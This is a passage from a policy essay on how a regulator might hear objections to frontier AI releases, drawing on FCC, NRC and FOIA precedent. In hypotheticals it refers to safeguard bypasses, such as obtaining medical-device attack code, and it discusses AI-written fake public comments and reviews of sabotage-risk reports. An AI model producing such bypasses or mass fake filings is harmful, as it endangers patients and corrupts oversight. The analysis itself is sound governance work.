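FCC staff nevertheless sent the deal to an administrative judge two months later, citing possible price increases and job losses. Next TV's *Standard General's Soo Kim* reports that Kim, who ran the firm, called the referral the deal's "kill shot". The purchase collapsed in May 2023, when its financing expired. The cable companies may have been right about prices, but the delay ended the deal before the judge ruled on it. A rival AI developer could win the same way if its objection led to a hearing that outlasted the model's commercial life.

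### Payment to withdraw an objection

An objector can also profit by charging the developer to withdraw its objection. This works when the developer would lose more by waiting than by settling and a private deal can end the case. The FCC has dealt with this problem for decades.

American radio and television stations need a license, which they must renew every few years. Outsiders can file a petition to deny the renewal, and until 1996 a would-be broadcaster could also file a competing application for the license. After the fight over WLBT in Mississippi, community groups used petitions to press stations about their hiring and programs. Groups often withdrew their petitions after the stations promised changes.

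At first, the FCC refused to let stations reimburse these groups for their costs. In 1972, the D.C. Circuit rejected an absolute ban on reimbursement in a case brought by the same church office that had opposed WLBT. The FCC's *In re Petitions for Special Relief of Citizens Communications Center* (1979) approved reimbursement in six settlements, but only for documented expenses of representing the groups before the agency.

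In the 1980s, the FCC heard allegations that some people were filing only to be bought off. *Artistic Licenses* (1989), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a challenge to three Los Angeles stations by the National Hispanic Media Coalition. The coalition said the stations hired too few Hispanic people, and it also wanted one of their licenses for itself. According to the article, the government rarely took a license away, but challengers with political clout could usually "wrangle some favors out of nervous station owners". The coalition's complaint may have been sincere, but a station owner facing years of legal fees had a reason to settle either way.

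When the FCC asked for comments on the problem in 1988, nearly everyone who addressed it, including public interest groups, called the abuse serious. The agency announced new limits in the Federal Register (1989):

- A station could pay a petitioner to withdraw only up to the petitioner's "legitimate and prudent" expenses.
- A competing applicant could receive nothing if it withdrew before the judge's initial decision, and only its expenses after that.
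- If a petitioner withdrew in return for a promised reform, the FCC had to approve the agreement. It would presume that a deal was improper if the station paid the petitioner to carry out the reform.

The FCC treated the two groups differently because a competing applicant might win a valuable license, while a petitioner could win only a ruling. The agency thought fewer members of the public would report bad stations without reimbursement. *Threats to file petitions to deny or informal objections* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also forbids payment for dropping a threat to file. Without that ban, the payoff could be made before the petition was filed.

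It isn't clear how much the cap reduced abuse. There is no known count of payoffs before and after 1989, and Congress abolished competing applications at renewal in 1996, which could explain any later decline. Suspicion of abuse continued at least until 2000, when an FCC judge was examining whether a company that had applied for the license of a station in Reading, Pennsylvania, had abused the settlement process.

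The cap also had a drawback, because an objector that can't sell its withdrawal has less reason to drop its objection. The FCC applied a similar cap to disputes over wireless licenses, and by 1999 some of those cases were more than five years old. In *Limitations Waived on Payments in Settlement Agreements* (1999), the FCC lifted the cap for 90 days so that the parties could settle for any amount, but said it still strongly supported the rule. For AI, a cap on payments would therefore need a firm deadline for deciding the case.

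With both in place, the hospital network could recover what it spent testing the infusion pumps and could withdraw once the developer fixed the safeguard. A safety nonprofit that dropped its objection in return for a contract to audit the model would face the FCC's presumption against paid reforms. The presumption might block some useful audits, but it would also stop a developer from giving critics work in exchange for dropping their objections.

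### Fishing for confidential information

A rival may want to know how a developer trains its filters, and an attacker may want to know what those filters miss. If objectors could demand documents, as the parties to a trademark opposition can, both would have a reason to file even if they expected to lose.

A duty to answer can create the same problem even without an exchange of documents. For example, a rival might claim that the developer hasn't shown that its filters catch reworded requests, and a convincing reply might explain how the filters work. The rival would benefit from that explanation even if the launch went ahead on time, so abolishing the automatic stay would not help. The agency could receive the full reply and give objectors only a summary, but that would make it harder for an objector like the hospital network to spot a mistake in the developer's evidence.

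### Flooding the agency

In 2017, the FCC asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

A campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million of the fake comments. It spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents a comment, on firms that were supposed to recruit real supporters, but nearly all of them made up the responses. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021), the organizers ignored warning signs and hid the industry's role, and three of the firms paid $4.4 million in penalties. A 19-year-old college student apparently produced another 7.7 million fake comments on the other side of the debate, according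 to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*.

The FCC's chairman had already proposed the repeal, so the comments may have changed little except how popular the repeal looked. Mass comments might have had more effect in Southern California, where the regional air agency voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules to phase down gas heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, which sells AI-assisted advocacy software. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments.

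Five replies can't show how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign, and its chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, according to Government Technology. In March 2026, 22 California officials asked prosecutors to investigate this campaign and another, as reported in CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

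In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a version of GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. People he later tested could not tell them from human comments. Weiss told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

#### What AI agents change

AI agents could write thousands of different objections to a model, each with its own test results and a plausible account of what went wrong. Unlike a mass of identical letters, these couldn't all be dealt with in one answer. If checking each objection took two hours, 2,000 of them would keep six employees busy for about 17 weeks. Software projects have already had this problem. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many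 AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. A few months earlier, though, a researcher using AI tools had sent them a list of possible bugs that led to about 50 fixes.

AI could also help the agency sort the filings it receives. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could help agencies process public comments, and help courts and the public check what the agencies did with them. He gives the example of a federal air-quality standard, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

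Objections to a model should be easier to sort than opinions about air quality, because software can rerun a reported bypass to see whether it works. Suppose five of the 2,000 objections are genuine, and an automated check passes 90% of genuine ones and 5% of the rest. Six people could read the remaining 104 or so in less than a week, but the check would wrongly reject one in ten genuine objections.

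Caputo proposes that agencies document how they test each AI system they use and that courts defer more to agencies that audit their systems properly. An agency that uses AI to sort filings could, for instance, add test filings that describe known flaws and publish how many the AI missed. It would also need to avoid using a system made by the developer under review.

Mass filings can help either a developer or its rival, depending on what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If the launch can then go ahead, the developer's allies have a reason to flood the agency with filings. If the launch must keep waiting, the rival has a reason to do so.

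### What each remedy would cost honest objectors

A filing fee would deter mass filings much more than it would deter rivals. At $150, the price of a trademark letter of protest, 20,000 comments would cost $3 million, but the rival in the earlier example would hardly notice the fee. The fee could also deter an unpaid researcher or a patient, so the agency should refund it when an objection has merit.

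A rule could require objectors to disclose who is paying them, as section 505(q) does for drug petitioners. This would have exposed the broadband industry's role in 2017. An objector with a financial interest can still be right, as the short sellers in the Cassava case showed, but officials would know where to look for exaggeration. A small research group might lose a donor who feared retaliation from a developer, though letting only the agency see the names would reduce that risk.

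Sworn certification makes impersonation a crime and gives real objectors a reason to be careful. Petitions to deny a broadcast license must include a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the facts. The same rule for AI would exclude many outsiders who find a gap in a developer's published report but have no inside knowledge. It could also scare off employees who want to stay anonymous. An oath that the evidence is genuine and that the objector has left out nothing important would be enough.

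The threshold showing is probably the best filter, provided it depends on a result the agency can reproduce. Filers can use AI to make a bad argument sound expert, but a made-up bypass will fail when the agency tries it on its own copy of the model. This filter would most hurt the university group, whose biology results need specialist graders, and anyone without access to the model before launch.

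Limiting each party to one filing would have stopped ViroPharma from sending the FDA 43 submissions about one drug. A rival could get around the limit by having others file on its behalf, as some patent opponents in India did. The limit would also prevent a hospital from reporting a second way around the model's safeguards that it found a week after reporting the first, unless the rule made an exception for new evidence.

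Estoppel would stop a rival from repeating its arguments but, as in patent law, it would also give honest objectors such as the hospital network a reason to wait. Limiting estoppel to the arguments the agency had decided, rather than everything the objector could have raised, would avoid most of that harm.

Cost awards change the rival's calculation more. Suppose the agency could charge an objector $500,000 for filing in bad faith, and caught half of the weak objections that failed. In the last row of the table, the expected penalty would be about $248,000, turning the rival's $50,000 gain into a loss of nearly $200,000. A small nonprofit that had done nothing wrong might still see the same penalty as a threat to its existence. The patent office's order against OpenSky suggests a sensible limit, because it made OpenSky pay for abusing the process, not for losing.

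Removing the automatic stay would do the most to discourage rivals from abusing the process. Honest objectors could still file, but they might win too late to matter, especially if the developer published the model's weights before the agency ruled. For open-weight models, a short stay after an official has reproduced the flaw would protect honest objectors without letting every filer delay the launch.

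### Developers who abuse the window

Developers can also misuse a contest window. A company could announce a release in a technical appendix on a Friday evening. Or it could publish a short summary on the first day of a 30-day window and 40,000 pages of test records on the 25th, leaving outsiders five days to read them. A public register of releases would solve the problem of hidden notices, and restarting the 30 days after any major late disclosure would remove most of the benefit of delay. Developers would still need a way to correct small errors without restarting the window.

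A regulated industry can also buy supportive comments in bulk, as the net neutrality campaign shows. The consultant who hired CiviClick in California works for a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, according to Takemura. Rules on disclosure and certification should therefore cover supporters as well as objectors.

A developer might even arrange a weak objection to its own model. If the agency refused to reconsider issues it had already decided, a group friendly to the developer could raise the pump flaw first, argue it badly and lose. When the hospital network later brought working attack code, the agency would refuse to consider it. An earlier ruling should therefore never block new evidence from someone else.

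### Officials who use objections as a pretext

Officials may welcome an objection because they already want to punish the company. In early 2025, the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, revived three complaints against local ABC, CBS and NBC stations. His predecessor had dismissed them, saying they were "seeking to weaponize" the agency, according to TheWrap's *Complaints of Bias, 'News Distortion' Against CBS, ABC and NBC Reinstated*.

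On April 28, 2026, the FCC ordered eight ABC stations to apply for license renewal at least two years early, saying it was investigating them for possible discrimination. The day before, President Trump had called for ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the FCC had not called for an early renewal in more than five decades. After the order, a coalition of conservative groups petitioned against the renewals, accusing the network of bias.

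ABC sued in August. On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licenses, finding that the network was likely to prove the agency had retaliated against it for protected speech. "This is not a close case," she wrote (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). An FCC spokesperson called the decision "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*).

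An administration in a dispute with an AI developer could also reopen an old release and wait for friendly groups to object. Amazon's report about Fable 5 reached officials who were already at odds with Anthropic, and a formal window would give such officials more reports to choose from. ABC's stations stayed on the air during the 211 days between the FCC's order and the ruling, but a model on hold for that long could be out of date before a judge ruled.

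Congress can no longer rely on an independent agency to prevent this. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president, as Caputo explains. The law could instead let officials reopen a release only on new technical evidence, and let the developer ask a judge for a ruling within days. Requiring new evidence would barely hinder the hospital network, since its objection would rest on a bypass that nobody had reported before.

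## Can an objection be heard without exposing security details?

To prove its objection, the hospital network would have to give the agency the wording that gets past the model's safeguards. If the agency published the file, as agencies usually do with public comments, anyone could use that wording against a hospital that hadn't protected its pumps. The developer's reply might reveal more. But if the agency kept everything secret, the network couldn't check the reply, and nobody else could tell whether the agency had decided the case sensibly.

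### What needs to stay secret

Much of the file is harmless. An agency could sort it roughly like this:

| Who can see it | What they see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The model version and release date, the kinds of danger tested and who tested them, the pass marks, the overall results, and the grounds and outcome of each objection |
| Vetted reviewers | The exact wording of a bypass, full test transcripts, the test questions, and the design of filters and monitoring |
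| Government only | Intelligence about particular attackers, classified test methods, and details that would help someone build a weapon |

Each objection would then have a public summary and a sealed part. The summary could include the fact that a tester had obtained attack code for a medical device in 38 of 50 attempts, and what the agency did about it. Whether to name the pump is harder to decide, because naming it would show attackers where to look but also let other hospitals know what to protect. The agency could warn the manufacturer and those hospitals privately, then name the pump once they had a fix.

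An agency could withhold the details of a bypass temporarily. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and the agency could follow a similar schedule. That works for a hosted model, which the developer can patch for everyone. It may never work for open weights, because people keep the flawed copies. The university group's biology results may also have to stay secret indefinitely, since patching the model doesn't make a dangerous answer safe to publish.

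### Should the review criteria be secret?

The White House has kept even its framework for reviewing models secret. More than 25 organizations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, have asked the White House to publish it, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Officials previewed the framework for selected companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request federal records.

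The best argument for secrecy is that published criteria would show sophisticated attackers what the government checks and, by omission, what it doesn't. The Next Web notes that the administration hasn't made this argument publicly. Developers could also train a model to pass published tests without making it safer.

Both arguments are convincing for the test questions, but much less so for the rest. The Next Web argues that an attacker learns little from knowing that a review exists, who conducts it and how long it takes. A list of the dangers covered could reveal a gap, but the FRONTIER Act already names chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, so an equally general list would reveal almost nothing new. Whether to publish the pass marks is the hardest question. Attackers would learn from a published mark how much failure the government tolerates. But they can find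 a released model's weaknesses by using it, whereas an objector who doesn't know the mark can't argue that a model missed it. Restaurant inspectors handle a similar problem by publishing the hygiene rules but not announcing their visits.

### How the nuclear regulator shares sensitive files

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets outsiders contest licenses even though the files may contain details that would help a thief or saboteur. For example, its notice *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility* (January 2025) concerns Urenco's request to handle uranium enriched to a higher level in the recycling and support systems of its New Mexico plant. The public could read the environmental information Urenco submitted, but not its main description of the proposed changes.

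Anyone whose interests the change might affect had 60 days to request a hearing, but people who needed the sensitive files had to ask for them within the first 10. They had to describe the interest at stake and explain why the public versions weren't enough to support a specific objection.

The rules are stricter for safeguards information, which includes how a plant protects itself against theft and sabotage. Each reader must show a "need to know" and enough technical competence, their own or an expert's, to use the material. Each must also submit fingerprints, pass a background check and pay $369. The NRC may inspect the place where readers plan to keep the files, or readers can view them at an approved location.

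NRC staff have 10 days to decide whether the requester is likely to have standing and needs the files. If they refuse, the requester has five days to challenge the decision before an administrative judge. If they agree to share ordinary sensitive files, a company that the disclosure would harm has five days to object. Anyone given access may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement or accept a protective order, which sets binding terms for handling the information. They normally have 25 days after receiving the files to submit objections based on them, even if the general deadline has passed.

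The target schedule allows this much time:

| Day | Ordinary sensitive files | Safeguards information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice published | Notice published |
| 10 | Deadline to request access | Deadline to request access |
| 20 | Staff decide on standing and need | Staff decide on standing and need |
| 40 | Staff propose the terms of access | Background check continues |
| 190 | | Staff finish the check and propose the terms |
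| 3 days after a judge's order | Access begins | Access begins |
| 28 days after the order | Objections due | Objections due |

If the staff used all their time and the judge ruled the same day, objections based on ordinary sensitive files would be due on day 68, and those based on safeguards information on day 218. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in less than 218 days, so someone objecting to an AI release could still be waiting for a background check when the next model came out. An agency would therefore need to vet people in advance. The hospital network could have two of its engineers cleared before any launch, and they could then read a file the day the agency approved the request.

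The 10-day deadline would also be hard on objectors to AI releases. The NRC warns that broad requests for safeguards information will probably fail, so requesters have to say which objection a document would support before they have read it. The hospital network could do that, because it already has a bypass and wants to see the developer's answer. The university group might suspect only that the developer's biology tests were weak. An index of the withheld documents, with a sentence about each, would help the group request the right one.

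Access to sensitive files doesn't guarantee that an objector will be heard before the regulator decides. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Application for Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses* (2026) invited objections to a change in how the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida analyzes possible pipe ruptures. If the NRC concludes that there is no significant hazard, it can approve the change first and hold any hearing later. It normally waits 60 days before approving, but an objection based on sensitive files might not be due until day 68. Holding the hearing after approval could suit a small update to a hosted model, but not a release of open weights, which can't be recalled.

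#### Disputes over closed hearings

Outsiders have sometimes argued their case in closed hearings. In 2004, the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League was opposing a test of fuel containing plutonium at the Catawba plant in South Carolina. Its expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, got access to security information, and a licensing board heard the dispute in closed session. The test went ahead in 2005. The league had a real chance to challenge the company's security plans, but people living near the plant couldn't judge how well the company had answered Lyman.

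The NRC can refuse a request for a closed hearing, though. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group opposed to storing spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, won a ruling in 2006 that the NRC had to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack there. The agency then concluded that the effects would not be significant. The group asked for a closed hearing to challenge the sensitive evidence behind that conclusion, but the NRC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011. The hospital network could likewise force an agency to study a danger and then never see the study. An AI law would have to say when objectors are entitled to a closed hearing.

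#### Faster hearings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been speeding up its hearings, which could disadvantage objectors who have to wait for files. Its *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, published in March 2026, proposed finishing most contested cases within 8 to 14 months and having objectors provide more of their evidence in their first filing. People still waiting for sensitive files would have the least to offer at that stage.

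The final rule dropped that requirement, according to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* by the investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026). The rule took effect on December 3, 2026. Complex cases keep the 60-day window for requesting a hearing, while most license renewals and amendments get 45 days and the simplest cases get 30. Hearings now begin soon after the agency accepts an objection for review, instead of after the staff finish their technical work. The NRC's chairman said the rule "preserves public participation" (quoted in Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

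The new targets leave too little time for the 2025 access timetable. The NRC now aims to finish the hearing on a typical amendment within 217 days of the notice. At the pace in the table, an objection based on safeguards information would be due on day 218. Perhaps few amendments depend on such information, but for those that do, the agency would have to speed up its background checks or extend the case.

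The agency has also weakened a check that didn't depend on outsiders. It used to hold a hearing on each new reactor after the staff's safety review, even if nobody had objected, so officials with access to the whole file could question the staff's work. *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the replacement as an informal meeting. TMIA's critical account, *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*, says the meeting takes place about 30 days after the agency accepts an application, before the safety review exists, and produces no findings. Losing this independent check matters more when outsiders can't read the evidence.

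### Who should read the file for the objector?

A protective order lets the objector's own people read the evidence. This is the best arrangement for the hospital network because its engineers know the pumps. If the developer replied that its monitoring would catch an attacker within an hour, the engineers could point out that a pump would fail within a minute.

Such an order has limits. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a judge could stop a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained only through the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. The newspaper could still publish the same facts if it learned them elsewhere. An agency could therefore forbid the network to reveal the developer's filter design, but it would have much more trouble stopping the network from disclosing a bypass its own engineers had found. A rival's engineers would also remember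 what they had read, whatever the order said, and some rivals might file objections mainly to see the confidential material. Courts often deal with this by restricting the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts.

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. Britain introduced them in 1997, at first for people it wanted to deport on national security grounds, and Canada later adopted a similar system. The main criticism is that after reading the secret evidence, advocates generally can't discuss the case with the people they represent without permission. If the government says a man met a terrorist in Leeds on March 3, the advocate can't ask him whether he was somewhere else that day, such as in the hospital. In 2011, most of Britain's special advocates told the government that these closed proceedings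 were inherently unfair.

British judges have reduced the problem in some cases. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which could confine them to their homes for much of the day, had to be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. The hospital network would likewise need a summary of what the developer relies on, such as monitoring and account bans, so that its engineers could tell the advocate what to ask. The unfairness would also be less serious than in control order or deportation cases, because nobody is accusing the network of anything. An advocate seems most useful when the evidence is classified, or when the objector is a rival who shouldn't see it.

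The FRONTIER Act relies instead on the licensed assessors that very large developers must hire. An assessor would see unredacted records and could question the developer's staff. The developer could impose confidentiality rules, but the assessor would have to describe any important limits on its access. Because one assessor could examine everything, far fewer people would handle the secrets than if each objector had its own experts. But the developer would choose and pay the assessor, which would assess the company as a whole. The assessor would have no duty to find out whether the hospital's pumps were safe, or to tell the hospital what it had found.

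### Who could dispute a redaction?

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would let developers black out parts of the transparency report they publish at launch. They could do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the missing information for at least five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. They could also delay publishing the report if they deployed a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, provided the Under Secretary still received it on time.

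The limits on redacting an assessor's report are tighter. The grounds are similar, plus privacy, but redactions would be allowed only "to the extent reasonably necessary". The developer would have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

If the redactions went too far, the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and could inspect the full report privately. The hospital network would have to persuade one of those officials to ask for a review, and a state attorney general might have only the redacted copy to go on.

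Even if a dispute succeeded, the decision could come 70 days after the assessor delivered the report. For example, if the developer received the report on July 1, it could publish it on July 31. If a state attorney general complained on August 10, the decision might come on September 9. The bill also provides this review only for assessors' reports. It creates no comparable way to dispute redactions in the transparency report at launch, which outsiders would rely on most, although the Under Secretary could write stricter rules for justifying those redactions.

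A FOIA request wouldn't fill the gap, because the bill exempts the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives. Normally, an agency that withholds part of a document must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two. Under a blanket exemption, officials could withhold harmless pages along with dangerous ones. The exemption reassures developers, who might otherwise give an assessor as little in writing as possible. A narrower exemption could protect the dangerous details and still let the university group see which tests an assessor had reviewed.

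### How much can a public reader judge?

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because AI was helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The estimate is therefore a good test of how redaction affects readers.

A reader can still learn a lot from the result. METR gave an estimate and a likely cause, and said that important evidence was missing. Its public measurements of released models also show rapid progress, though they can't show how much of it comes from AI doing research inside one company. But readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to its estimate. Even careful people who saw that evidence might disagree, since much of it was open to several interpretations.

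The university group could quote METR's estimate to argue that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. But if Anthropic offered another interpretation of the hidden data, the group could not rebut it. An agency would have to let a vetted reviewer read the evidence on the group's behalf, or decide the point itself.

An official would also find it hard to rule on Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Withholding the evidence may serve the public, because helping competitors speed up could leave everyone less time to make AI safe, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. The official could accept the redactions on either ground, since the FRONTIER Act allows developers to protect trade secrets.

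Earlier reviews show which criticisms are still possible after a report is redacted. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. It criticized a staff survey for its sample size and for the wording and framing of its questions. Anyone who knew that 16 people had answered could have criticized the sample size. But an outsider would need the list of questions to judge the framing, and METR had that list for its updated review, in a nonpublic supplement that also included some results from internal monitoring.

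An assessor can at least tell readers whether the missing parts matter. At the top of its report on four developers in early 2026, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could compare them. The FRONTIER Act would require a description and justification of redactions, but not a statement of whether they matter to the assessor's conclusions. Adding one would take little effort and reveal nothing an attacker could use.

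### When developers redact too much

Developers have an incentive to redact more than necessary. They may face lawsuits and angry officials if they publish a detail that helps an attacker, while the worst likely result of hiding a harmless one is an argument months later. The examples Anthropic removed from the public version of its August risk report made its monitoring look weaker, though that alone doesn't show that the company removed them for that reason.

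"Risk-prevention mechanisms" is an especially broad ground for redaction. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters, but a less candid company could argue that describing its filters at all, or even admitting to a gap, might help an attacker. That would be reasonable while the gap was open. After the company closed it, secrecy would mainly spare the company embarrassment.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the US Air Force withhold an accident report that it said would reveal military secrets, without requiring a judge to read the report. The widows of three civilians killed in a 1948 B-29 crash in Georgia had sued and asked for it. In 2000, the daughter of one of the men found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning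 that even details about the aircraft could have been sensitive during the Cold War.

A judge reading privately in 1953 could have separated the maintenance failures from the details of the plane, though the result might not have changed. The FRONTIER Act's private inspection could do the same for AI if objectors could request it. The official who approved the model should not carry out the inspection, because a redaction that hides a developer's mistake may also hide the agency's.

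Disputes over redactions also need to be settled quickly. If an objector needs a redaction lifted to finish a filing, a reviewer could rule within three days, and the objector's deadline could pause in the meantime so that developers gain no time by hiding harmless pages. To stop objectors from disputing every redaction, the agency could limit each of them to the few passages that bear on their objection. It could also require an expiry date on each redaction, so that a developer would have to explain why it wanted to keep hiding a flaw it had fixed.
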